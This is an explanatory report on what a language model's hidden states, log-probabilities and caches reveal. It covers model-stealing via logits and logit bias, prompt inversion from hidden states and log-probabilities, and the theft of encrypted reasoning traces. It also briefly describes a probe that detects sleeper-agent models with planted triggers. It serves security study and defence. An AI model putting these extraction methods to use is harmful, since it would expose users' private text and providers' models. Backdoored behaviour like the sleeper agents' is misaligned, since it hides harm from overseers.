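# Access to a language model's internal states: what open weights and closed APIs expose to attackers

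## What are a model's internal states, and who can see them?

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates what text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The program computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states or activations, between receiving its input and producing its output. Chatbot users never see these numbers. People who can record them have learned to identify many things from them, including the grammar of a sentence and signs that a model is about to start misbehaving in a way someone planted in it. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

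Who can record a model's internal states depends on how the developer distributes the model. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their leading models through a closed API, a service that runs the model on the provider's machines and returns only the outputs the provider chooses. Meta, DeepSeek and other companies have published weights, the numbers set by training that define a model. Anyone who downloads such an open-weight model can run it on their own machine and record every intermediate number. Most people who do this are researchers or hobbyists, but the same access could interest someone who wants to copy a company's model, find out what another person typed, or recover knowledge that a developer tried to suppress.

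### One prompt, start to finish

This section uses the example of the prompt "The capital of France is" given to Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with about 8 billion weights. The model is small and dates from 2024, but its layout is typical and researchers still train new models on it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, gives most of the dimensions below.

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In English, a Llama 3 token averages a little under four characters. This prompt has five tokens, not counting a marker for the start of the text. Meta rounds the vocabulary size to 128,000; *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a study that trains models on the Llama 3 architecture, lists the exact figure of 128,256.

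The program then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that it looks up in a table. The table has one row per vocabulary entry and accounts for about 525 million of the 8 billion weights. At this stage, the embedding for " France" is the same regardless of the rest of the sentence.

Llama 3 8B adds context to each token's list of numbers in its 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention part moves information between tokens. It computes three kinds of shorter list from each token's list: queries, keys and values. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and uses them to average the values. This is how information about " France" can reach the position of " is". The MLP works on each token separately. It expands the token's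 4,096 numbers to 14,336, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 4,096.

Neither part overwrites what came before. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the update as a sum. Leaving out some rescaling steps, and with h standing for a token's list of numbers:

h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output

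This h is the hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers for each token at each layer. After the last layer, the h for " is" equals its original embedding plus 64 additions, two from each layer. Because everything passes through this running sum, it is an obvious place to look for what the model has computed so far about a token.

The program uses only the last position's final hidden state to pick the next token. It multiplies those 4,096 numbers by another large table to get 128,256 scores, called logits, one for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax formula converts the logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability. It is always at or below zero, and zero means certainty. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a guide to Google's Gemini models, gives an example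 in which a model labels a lukewarm restaurant review. The log-probabilities are −0.0214 for "Neutral", −4.8219 for "Positive" and −5.6293 for "Negative", or about 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4%.

Finally, the program draws a token from these probabilities (ideally " Paris"), adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. A chatbot user sees only the word. Seventeen bits are enough to specify one token out of 128,256. The hidden states behind that token consist of 4,096 numbers in each of 32 layers, or 131,072 numbers in total, which take up about two million bits at the usual 16 bits each.

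### What stays in memory

Serving software doesn't need to keep most internal states, so it normally discards a hidden state once the next layer has used it. But it saves the keys and values in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token. It can reuse them because a token in this kind of model attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the keys and values for "The capital of France is" stay the same however the text continues.

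The cache is big. Llama 3 8B computes 32 sets of queries per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, a choice Meta made partly to shrink the cache. Each key and each value has 128 numbers, so across the model's 32 layers the cache holds 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers per token, half as many as the hidden states. At two bytes per number, the cache for a 1,024-token prompt takes up about 134 megabytes.

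Providers also keep caches between requests, because many requests open with the same long instructions. According to OpenAI's guide to prompt caching, the cache holds key-value tensors (arrays of numbers), not the tokens themselves, and OpenAI may store them, encrypted, on the machines that run the model. For its recent models, customers can choose a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes or 12 hours, but OpenAI may keep entries longer. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* states that entries last until five minutes after their last use by default, or an hour for a higher price, and that Anthropic promptly deletes them from memory when they expire.

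Numbers computed from a person's text can remain in a cache after the request that produced them has ended. They are part of the attack surface, meaning all the points where an adversary can extract information from a system or influence it. How well storing tensors instead of tokens protects the text depends on how hard it is to recover the tokens from the tensors. Customers cannot see the cache, but they can see how many of their tokens came from it. OpenAI recommends separate cache keys for separate users, partly to prevent one user from submitting guesses and watching for cache hits to learn what another has sent.

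### Reading a hidden state with a probe

No one can look at 4,096 numbers and see "France". The simplest tool for the job is a linear probe, a very small model that someone trains to predict one property of the text from the hidden state:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of 4,096 weights and b is a single number. The dot product w·h multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w and adds up the results. To train the probe, a researcher runs many texts through the model, records h at some layer, labels each text by whether it mentions a European city, and adjusts w and b until texts with one label score high and texts with the other score low. The language model itself does not change during this training. The probe has 4,097 parameters, about one for every two million weights in the model.

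Some probes need even less than that. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appears in the prompt. The researchers took prompts in which the model answers yes when asked whether it is doing something dangerous, and matching prompts in which it answers no. They subtracted the average hidden state of one group from that of the other and used the difference as w. Although they used no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour, the score separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the chance that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random untriggered one, so guessing gives 50%.) However, these models had an artificial and apparently very conspicuous switch inside them. In general, a successful probe shows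 only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

Training a probe requires only copies of the hidden states h and some labels. A person can train one without the weights or the ability to alter the model, as long as somebody else supplies the hidden states.

### Levels of access

Readout means recording hidden states, or quantities computed from them, without changing the model. Three common methods change a model or its behaviour from the inside. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training. Weight editing changes selected weights directly to alter a learned fact or a behaviour. Steering adds a vector to the hidden states during a run, which changes the output but not the weights. The table shows which of these operations each kind of access allows.

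| Access | What the user can see | What the user can change | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | The generated text, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | The prompt and a few settings | Black-box |
| Text with log-probabilities | Also the log-probability of each output token and of a few alternatives | The prompt and a few settings | Grey-box |
| Hosted access to hidden states | Also the hidden states the host agrees to return | Nothing inside the model, unless the host also allows steering or training | Grey-box, or white-box if the host allows everything |
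| Downloaded weights | Everything: weights, hidden states, logits, cache | Everything: steering, weight editing, fine-tuning | White-box |

Black-box access means seeing only a model's outputs, grey-box access means seeing some internal quantities, and white-box access means being able to see and change everything. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms in much the same way to propose access levels for outside evaluators, though it classes fine-tuning on the user's own data as grey-box. Some companies sell this kind of fine-tuning through an API, so a customer can change a model's weights without seeing them.

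The commercial services mostly fall in the top two rows. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its API, lists extra outputs that developers can request. These include log-probabilities and the model's reasoning in encrypted form, but not hidden states. Google's service returns between 1 and 20 alternatives per token, according to Dong. For a vocabulary the size of Llama 3's, 20 alternatives would be about 0.016% of the full list of scores.

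Hosted access to hidden states exists mainly for research. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a programming library, NNsight, and a remote service, NDIF, that runs users' experiments on open-weight models as large as Llama 3.1 405B. The library lets researchers record the input and output of every component in the model. It also lets them change intermediate values, update weights and run training loops.

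A host could let outsiders read a model's internal states without letting them change anything, because the host's software controls which numbers leave the machine and which instructions it accepts. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company can offer evaluators even fairly deep tools through an API while keeping the parameters on its own servers. Published weights can't be restricted to reading in this way, because whoever holds them runs their own software and can save a hidden state, overwrite it or retrain the whole model.

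*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that models running on people's own hardware are harder for developers to monitor than hosted ones, or impossible. The paper also distinguishes release from access, since a model may be free to download but expensive to run. Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight high-end graphics processors, which the paper prices at $200,000 or more before the cost of servers. Many people can't afford to run the largest open models, but a company or government can. An 8-billion-parameter model can run on a personal computer.

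### Three things to protect

*How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) ranks access on a seven-step scale from fully closed to fully open and concludes that the risk of malicious use rises with openness. That conclusion is based partly on the judgement of an expert working group and is probably right as a generalisation. But it does not distinguish reading a model from changing one, and "malicious use" covers very different adversaries. A threat model is more specific because it states what is protected, from whom, and what that adversary can see and do.

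A model's hidden states depend only on its weights and the input text, so anyone who has both can recompute the states, apart from rounding differences. The states can therefore reveal a secret input or a secret model only to someone who lacks either the input or the weights.

**The provider's model** can be the target. The adversary is then a customer of a closed API, perhaps a competitor, who wrote the text but lacks the weights. They can send as many prompts as their budget allows and study the responses. An outside evaluator with generous access could do the same with more revealing data. Charnock and colleagues warn that log-probabilities can reveal details such as the size of the hidden state, and that activations and gradients (the signals used in training) could help someone recover parts of the model. An open-weight model is already public.

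Some attackers want **the user's text**. They may well have the model's weights but lack the input. Such an attacker could be an intruder who copies hidden states or a cache from the provider's machines, or a company that handles part of the computation for someone else. The attacker attempts prompt inversion, which means reconstructing the input text from hidden states or output probabilities. This text may be a patient's question to a chatbot, or the confidential instructions that a business puts in front of its customers' messages. Downloading an open model doesn't expose anyone's text, because the downloader gets hidden states only for prompts they supply. But a copy of the weights helps someone who has obtained another person's hidden states, because they can guess the text, compute the hidden states for each guess, and compare.

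**The knowledge and abilities inside the model.** Developers sometimes filter dangerous subjects out of the training data, or train a model not to discuss them. They hope to protect members of the public, who may never use the model. The attacker has downloaded the weights and can change anything about the model. Because the attacker also writes the prompts, there is no message or file to steal, and reading the hidden states helps only if a probe can extract something useful that the model's ordinary answers do not give. The attacker can instead fine-tune the model.

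## How much of the internal state leaks through a closed API?

Commercial closed APIs don't return hidden states, but they may return log-probabilities, which the model calculates directly from its final hidden state. In 2024, two research groups showed that a customer could reverse most of this calculation. Both used this to work out the width of an OpenAI model (the number of entries in its hidden state). One group also copied the final layer of two smaller OpenAI models.

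### Counting dimensions

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, start from the formula for the logits:

logits = W·h

Here h is the final hidden state, a list of d numbers, and W is the last table of weights, with one row of d weights for each entry in the vocabulary. In Llama 3 8B, multiplying W by h turns 4,096 numbers into 128,256. The longer output can't hold more independent information than the input, which is why the outputs can reveal d, the model's width.

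A toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens shows how. Suppose the rows of W are (2, 0) for "Paris", (1, 1) for "Lyon", (0, 2) for "the" and (1, −1) for "a". Each token's logit is the dot product of its row with h. Three prompts might give these results:

| Prompt | Hidden state | "Paris" | "Lyon" | "the" | "a" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
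| 3 | (5, 0) | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose a customer can see the four logits but not the hidden states. The third row of logits is exactly twice the first row minus the second. Any other prompt would also give a mixture of the first two rows, because every possible hidden state in this model is a mixture of (3, 1) and (1, 2). The columns are related too. In every row, the logit for "Lyon" is half the sum of the logits for "Paris" and "the", and the logit for "a" is half their difference. A customer who notices this can calculate all four logits from just two of them.

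The rank of a table is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a mixture of the others. For a table of logits, the rank can't exceed the model's width. It equals the width if the prompts are varied enough and W has no redundant columns, which is nearly always true of large models. A customer can therefore find the width by collecting logits for more and more prompts until the rank stops rising. It stops at 2 in the toy model and would stop at 4,096 in Llama 3 8B.

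Computers round their numbers, so with real logits no row is an exact mixture of others. Carlini and colleagues therefore use singular values, which measure how much the rows vary along each independent direction. The directions that the model uses have large singular values and those created by rounding have tiny ones, so the number of singular values before the sharp drop gives the width. They tested this on six open-weight models and got the width right to within one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, they got 757 because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

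### Copying the last layer

The same logits also reveal W almost completely. In the toy model, the customer can write the logits for prompts 1 and 2 as the two columns of a new table. Its rows are (6, 2) for "Paris", (4, 3) for "Lyon", (2, 4) for "the" and (2, −1) for "a". This table equals W·G, where G is a 2 × 2 matrix with the two hidden states as its columns. The customer knows W·G but neither W nor G.

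More prompts would not reveal G. A model with the table W·G and the hidden state G⁻¹·h produces the same logits as the original, because W·G·G⁻¹·h = W·h. Carlini and colleagues prove that this makes it impossible to recover W exactly for a transformer, the standard design that Llama 3 also uses. However, the missing part is fairly small. At the width of Llama 3 8B, G has about 17 million entries and W has 525 million.

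The hidden state leaks in the same partial way. A customer who has W·G can turn any complete set of logits into G⁻¹·h, which is the final hidden state in unfamiliar coordinates. In the toy model, prompt 3 becomes (2, −1), meaning twice the first hidden state minus the second. The change of coordinates hardly matters for a linear probe, because training can find weights that compensate for G. A probe on G⁻¹·h can therefore in principle draw every distinction that a probe on h can. An API that returned complete logits would reveal something close to the last layer's hidden state for each token it generated, but nothing of the earlier layers.

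### From a few log-probabilities to all of them

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned complete logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities, and only for the five most likely tokens.

The conversion to log-probabilities is only a minor obstacle. It subtracts the same amount from every logit for a given prompt, so the gaps between the tokens' values stay the same, and the customer can work with those gaps. For prompt 1 in the toy model, the logits 6, 4, 2 and 2 become log-probabilities of about −0.16, −2.16, −4.16 and −4.16.

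To see more than five tokens, the researchers used logit bias, a setting that adds a chosen amount to the logits of chosen tokens. Developers use it, for example, to limit a model to a few permitted answers. The researchers used it to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside one fixed token for comparison, and then subtracted the amount they had added. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave them the gap between each token's logit and the fixed token's for one prompt, using about one request for every four tokens.

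Hiding the log-probabilities would not have stopped this. With logit bias alone, a customer can test how large a boost a token needs before the model picks it, which reveals the gap between that token's logit and the top token's. Carlini and colleagues' most accurate version of this needed 3.7 requests per token, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available.

### The results for OpenAI's models

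OpenAI gave the researchers permission to try the method on five models it offered on 1 January 2024. Two of them, ada and babbage, had previously unconfirmed widths of 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the widths cost $1 and $2. Copying the final layers cost $4 and $12, or less than $20 for both models. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were exactly right and that, once the researchers had corrected for the unknown G, the copied weights differed from the real ones by less than 0.001 on average.

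The researchers also found the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo, a much more widely used model. This cost about $200 for one version and $800 for another. They did not copy the model's last layer, to keep the weights secure, but estimated that copying it would have cost under $2,000 for the first version and about $8,000 for the second. At OpenAI's request, they did not publish the width.

In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) report discovering the same leak independently. They put the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, at a cost of under $1,000. OpenAI's API gave slightly different scores when they repeated a request, perhaps because different machines were answering, so they had to sort the responses into groups that belonged together. Their figure remains an estimate because Carlini and colleagues could not publish the true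 one for comparison.

Finlayson and colleagues also found a benign use for the leak. The set of outputs that a model can produce is specific to its W, so customers could use it as a signature to check which model a provider is running or to detect an unannounced update. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that providers keep the leak as a feature because it lets outsiders audit them. This is a real benefit, since customers of a closed API otherwise have little besides the provider's word and the model's behaviour to judge by. But an honest provider could offer some of this benefit without the leak, for instance by publishing dated version numbers.

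Carlini and colleagues told every service they knew to be vulnerable before they published, and deleted the data they had taken from OpenAI's models. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. The paper suggests several ways to do this:

- Remove logit bias, or replace it with a list of forbidden tokens.
- Refuse requests that use logit bias and log-probabilities together. The method costs about ten times as much without the combination.
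- Add noise to the logits, which also makes them less useful to honest customers.
- Add decoy dimensions to W. The researchers made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide instead of 768.

The prices above therefore apply to an API that no longer exists, and OpenAI has since retired ada and babbage. The rank argument still holds for any model whose last step multiplies a short list of numbers by a long table.

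### How little of the model this is

Copying W gives an attacker only the model's last layer. W holds about 6.5% of the weights in Llama 3 8B, and the share shrinks as models grow. In Llama 3.1 405B, which has a width of 16,384, W has about 2.1 billion weights, roughly half a percent of the model. Nearly all of the computation that determines the output happens in earlier layers, and the copy of W doesn't reveal it.

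Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the method to a second layer, because it depends on a plain multiplication and earlier layers contain nonlinear functions. They also see no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer. The width gives some indication of a model's overall size, which companies often keep secret, and a known W might help with other attacks. Still, a competitor who wants to imitate a model would probably do better to train on its answers. The paper does not settle whether copying weights is a bigger threat than training on answers.

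### Recovering a prompt from log-probabilities

Log-probabilities can also leak text, because they depend on everything the model has read so far, including the system message, which contains a business's instructions and is hidden from the customer. Someone who studies the log-probabilities may be able to reconstruct the hidden text, which is one form of prompt inversion.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, trained a separate language model to guess the prompt from a series of log-probability lists. An earlier method used only the list for the first generated token, because each list has as many entries as the vocabulary and is expensive to obtain. Nazir and colleagues used the rank result to shrink the lists. If a model's width is d, slightly more than d of the log-probabilities contain all the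 information in the full list, just as two scores were enough in the toy model. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they calculated that their method could use 21 lists and still cost less than the earlier method with one.

The system was trained on two million prompts. The table shows how often it recovered a prompt word for word from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights. Each step is one generated token.

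| Steps in training | Steps in the test | Prompts like those in training | Requests for code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24.3% | 3.2% |
| 16 | 16 | 40.5% | 23.4% |
| 16 | 32 | 45.4% | 56.7% |
| 32 | 32 | 47.0% | 59.6% |
| 32 | 64 | 51.1% | 60.5% |

The best earlier result on the requests for code was 17%, from a method that used only the model's written answers. The best earlier method based on log-probabilities reached 8%.

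More steps help because a model's answer tends to repeat or paraphrase the prompt, and it may not reach a particular detail until late. In one example, the system could identify "afraid" in the prompt only after the model had generated "fear". In that example, it also worked out "felt" once the model had generated "have", a less directly related word. The gains from longer answers eventually level off.

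The 60% figure comes from favourable conditions. With Llama 3 Instruct as the target, the share of coding requests recovered exactly fell to about 22%. For prompts from a set of conversations with an AI assistant, the share was 13% with Llama 2 Chat and 5% with Llama 3 Instruct. Nazir and colleagues suspect that Llama 3's more thorough safety and instruction training makes it harder to invert.

System messages, the most obvious target, were much harder to recover than ordinary prompts. The researchers' reconstructions scored about 8 and 11 out of 100 on two collections of system messages, using BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording, compared with 79 on ordinary prompts like those in the training data. Further training on 50 examples from each collection improved the results, but the reconstructions still missed many details.

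An attacker would also have to train a system for each target. Nazir and colleagues trained theirs on Llama 2, and when they applied it to Mistral 7B Instruct, another company's model, it did worse than the method that used only written answers. Training on a closed model would require buying log-probabilities for a very large number of prompts. The attacker would also need to choose which tokens to see scores for, usually through logit bias, a setting that some but not all APIs had dropped by 2025.

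Nazir and colleagues attacked only open-weight models, so their results show how much information log-probabilities contain, not how often attackers use them to steal system messages. Withholding log-probabilities would stop their method but not all prompt inversion, since written answers alone were enough to recover 17% of the requests for code. An attacker with the hidden states from every layer would have much more information.

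### What the main APIs return in 2026

OpenAI still offers log-probabilities for some models. In 2023 the limit was five alternatives per token, according to its now-archived guide *Using logprobs* (2023). The limit is now higher. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports successfully requesting 20 alternatives from GPT-4.1 nano. OpenAI has restricted log-probabilities for newer models that reason before they answer. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 provide them only when the customer switches reasoning off.

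Anthropic appears to offer no log-probabilities. Its compatibility layer lets developers use software written for OpenAI's API with Claude. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores the settings for log-probabilities and logit bias, and the log-probability field in its responses is always empty. The page refers developers to Anthropic's own API for several features that the layer lacks, such as prompt caching, but not for log-probabilities.

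Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI service in July 2025, as Dong announced, and later withdrew them from newer models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, developers report that requests that had worked with Gemini 3 and 3.1 suddenly returned an error. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, another developer, J_Kvt, asked whether this was a bug and was told that the 3.x models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a developer in the other thread had lost them on version 2.5 too. Forum posts are weaker evidence than documentation, and Google Cloud's API reference still defines the settings, but the error messages are consistent with the reply J_Kvt received.

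Twenty alternatives per token is far less than the rank method needs. To find a width of 4,096, a customer must fill in a table with scores for the same set of at least 4,096 tokens across at least as many prompts. The top 20 tokens differ from prompt to prompt, so most of the table would stay empty without logit bias or a similar feature. The log-probabilities still available are useful for measuring how confident a model is in an answer, but they reveal much less than the combination of log-probabilities and logit bias that OpenAI offered at the start of 2024.

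### Hidden reasoning is not a hidden state

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes for thousands of tokens. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now hide this text, partly because competitors could use it to train their own models. To avoid storing it, they send it to the customer's software as an encrypted block, and the software sends the block back with the next request.

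Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues reported in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (August 2026) that the providers did not tie these blocks to the user or conversation they came from, and often not to the model either. The researchers used this weakness to recover hidden reasoning as readable text from all three companies' APIs. They had no originals to check the text against, so they could not confirm every word, but its length usually matched the number of reasoning tokens the API reported.

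The weakness exposed users as well as providers. Developers often publish logs of their sessions, including encrypted blocks that they can't read. Panfilov and colleagues examined 315,320 blocks from public logs and found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and keys for online services. Some of these appeared nowhere in the visible conversation, so a developer who had removed every password from the readable text could still have published one.

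Another researcher, Green, had warned the providers in May 2026 that the blocks were interchangeable, but by Green's account they did not acknowledge any security implications. After Panfilov and colleagues sent them the full results, all of the providers acknowledged the report and the attacks stopped working. In a web summary, Panfilov and colleagues attribute this largely to stricter checks on the blocks, such as making a block valid only in its original conversation and with the model that produced it. In the paper, they also suggest a more thorough fix, in which providers keep the reasoning on their own servers and give customers only a random reference number. Providers would then need more storage, and their APIs would be more complicated. Panfilov and colleagues also advise developers to delete the reasoning blocks from logs that may contain private information before sharing them.

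None of this revealed a hidden state. A model generates reasoning tokens in the same way as its visible answer, and the only difference is that the provider withholds them. With Llama 3's vocabulary, 10,000 tokens of reasoning would fit in about 21 kilobytes, while the hidden states that Llama 3 8B computes for those tokens would fill about 2.6 gigabytes. A competitor might well prefer the text, because it can train a model on text directly. Better encryption of reasoning doesn't protect log-probabilities, and an API can still leak reasoning text even if it returns no log-probabilities.

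## Can someone who sees the hidden states recover the user's text?

Someone who sees the hidden states can usually recover the user's text. Researchers who had a model's weights and the hidden state of every token in a short prompt could recover the prompt word for word almost every time. Even without the weights, they recovered most of the words in many prompts. The log-probability attacks in the previous section recovered at most about 60% of prompts exactly.

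### Different texts give different hidden states

It is not obvious that a hidden state should identify the text behind it, because some of the steps inside a model lose information. The rescaling in each layer, for example, gives practically the same result for a list of numbers and for the same list doubled. However, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this loss does not carry over to the model as a whole. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Their theorem has four main conditions:

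- The model is a transformer in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length.
- All its components are real-analytic, which roughly means perfectly smooth. The usual attention and rescaling formulas qualify, and so do the nonlinear functions in the MLPs of modern language models. A function with a sharp corner does not.
- The weights start out as random draws from a continuous distribution, such as the normal distribution.
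- Training takes a finite number of gradient descent steps (small adjustments to the weights that reduce the model's errors), with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Under these conditions, any two different prompts give different final hidden states at their last token, with probability one.

The proof treats the distance between the two prompts' hidden states as a function of the model's weights. Because every component is smooth in the required sense, this distance is either zero for all possible weights or zero only for an extremely thin set of them, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of falling in the thin set, just as a random point on the paper has zero probability of landing exactly on the curve. Training changes the weights,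 but the probability that they end up in that set remains zero. Someone could still build an exception by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

The theorem applies to exact numbers and gives no minimum distance between hidden states, so in practice rounding could erase a tiny difference. To check this, Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts through six models and compared about 5 billion pairs of hidden states, counting any pair less than 0.000001 apart as a match. They found no matches. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the most similar hidden states and added every possible next token to each. For two smaller models, this gave over 343 billion pairs per model, again with no matches.

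### Why left-to-right processing makes recovery cheap

Even if every prompt produces different hidden states, an attacker can't necessarily recover the prompt from them. Many websites store a scrambled version of each password, called a hash, which is unique for practical purposes. The only known way to reverse a good hash is to guess the whole password, and a nearly correct guess gives no sign of being close. If hidden states worked like this, an attacker would have to guess whole prompts. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are 128,000²⁰ possible 20-token prompts, or about 10¹⁰².

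A hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so an attacker can recover the text one token at a time. Suppose the attacker has the hidden states that Llama 3 8B computed at layer 16 for "The capital of France is". They run every token in the vocabulary through the first 16 layers as a one-token prompt and compare the results with the first leaked state. Only "The" matches. They then try every two-token prompt that starts with "The" until " capital" matches the second state, and repeat this for each remaining token.

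A 20-token prompt therefore needs at most 20 × 128,000 = 2.56 million checks. Doubling the prompt's length doubles this maximum, whereas it would square the number of possibilities if the attacker had to guess the whole prompt at once. The attacker can also keep the keys and values of the tokens already recovered, so each check processes only one new token.

Nikolaou and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called SIPIT. It uses gradients to estimate which change to the guessed token's embedding would bring its hidden state closer to the leaked one, then tests tokens with nearby embeddings first. On GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, SIPIT exactly recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens each, including the 10% made up of random tokens. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with about 65 minutes when tokens were tried in random order. On a compressed version of Llama 3.1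 8B, it recovered all 50 prompts of 10 tokens in about nine minutes each, testing about 270 candidates per token, or 0.21% of the vocabulary.

*Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025), which came out before the theorem, also describes a left-to-right search. An earlier version of the paper, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), gives the details. The attack uses a language model to put the most plausible next tokens first, which cuts the search to about 100 candidates per token. Recovering a 50-token prompt takes about two minutes instead of many hours. Graphics processors don't always round the same way, so the attacker accepts a close match rather than requiring an exact one.

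Thomas and colleagues tested their attack on 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens at six layers of two models. They recovered every prompt exactly from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and 99.7% to 100% of prompts from Llama 3.1 8B. The few errors mostly involved line breaks, hyphens and accidentally repeated words, where the attack accepted a plausible wrong token before reaching the right one. A smaller test with prompts of over 200 tokens gave similar results.

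Both methods need the weights and the hidden state at every position. The theorem implies that the last token's state alone identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that one state to future work.

### Fitting the whole prompt at once

In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) treat the embeddings of all the prompt's tokens as unknowns and adjust them together until the model produces hidden states close to the leaked ones. They then replace each embedding with the most similar embedding of a real token. This works well in early layers but becomes unstable in deeper ones, where the gradients can become extremely large. For deeper layers, they instead build each embedding from a fixed set of vectors and adjust only how much each vector contributes, within limits.

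The table shows their results for 479 short prompts given to Llama 2 7B. They used the first method at layer 2 and the second from layer 8 onwards. Token F1, scored out of 100, combines the share of the original tokens that the attack recovered with the share of its output that was correct.

| What the attacker sees | Prompts recovered exactly | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, layer 2 | 52.6% | 88.2 |
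| Hidden states, layer 8 | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| Hidden states, layer 16 | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| Hidden states, layer 24 | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| Hidden states, layer 32 (the last) | 4.0% | 56.0 |
| Output probabilities (earlier method) | 25.4% | 75.2 |
| Written answers (earlier method) | 16.2% | 75.9 |

Deep layers seem to retain the text. Working token by token, Thomas and colleagues recovered 99.7% of prompts from layer 26 of Llama 3.1 8B. The decline in the table probably comes mostly from the difficulty of fitting every token at once.

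The method works on long prompts. From layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, Dong and colleagues reconstructed a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens with a token F1 of 86.88. With the best settings, the average F1 for the 25 longest prompts was 96.7 in one set of health questions and 97.9 in another. None of these reconstructions was perfect. In one, the attack produced "boyfriend" instead of "friend", and elsewhere it inserted stray characters. A person's medical history would still be easy to read in a text with errors like these.

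Results also varied between models. Dong and colleagues recovered between 40% and 64% of long coding prompts word for word from Qwen2.5-Coder, a model for programming, depending on the dataset and settings. They suspect that a detail of its attention formula affected the result, but did not test this. The attack also worked on the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3, though it took about seven times as long and used ten times as much memory as on the smaller Llama.

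### Attacks without the weights

An attacker may see hidden states from a model whose weights are secret. Dong and colleagues give the example of an outside auditor who receives hidden states to look for signs of factual errors. They assume this auditor is "honest but curious", someone who follows the agreed procedure but also tries to learn what users wrote. The auditor can submit their own texts and see the resulting hidden states.

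The auditor can first check whether the secret model descends from a public one, as many commercial models do. Fine-tuning changes hidden states only slightly, so a detector trained on the states of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 could tell their descendants apart almost perfectly. However, using the public model to imitate its secret descendant and then running the earlier attack worked poorly, with a best token F1 of about 43.

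Training a separate model to translate hidden states back into text worked much better. Dong and colleagues trained T5, an older text-to-text model from Google, on pairs of known texts and their hidden states. It reached a token F1 of 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. A translator trained on Llama 3.1 also worked on the related model Llama 3, scoring 78.6 on counselling prompts.

The translator does worse on unfamiliar text. It exactly recovered 61% of short prompts that resembled its training data, but only 13% of short prompts from another collection. After training on about 9,500 general-purpose prompts, it could reconstruct questions about mental health but produced nothing meaningful for long coding prompts. It sometimes left out whole sentences, unlike the attack that uses the weights.

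Keeping the weights secret makes attacks that recover a user's text from hidden states less reliable, but doesn't rule them out. Secrecy protects the user most when the attacker can't submit test prompts or doesn't know what kind of text to expect.

### Which words are hardest to recover

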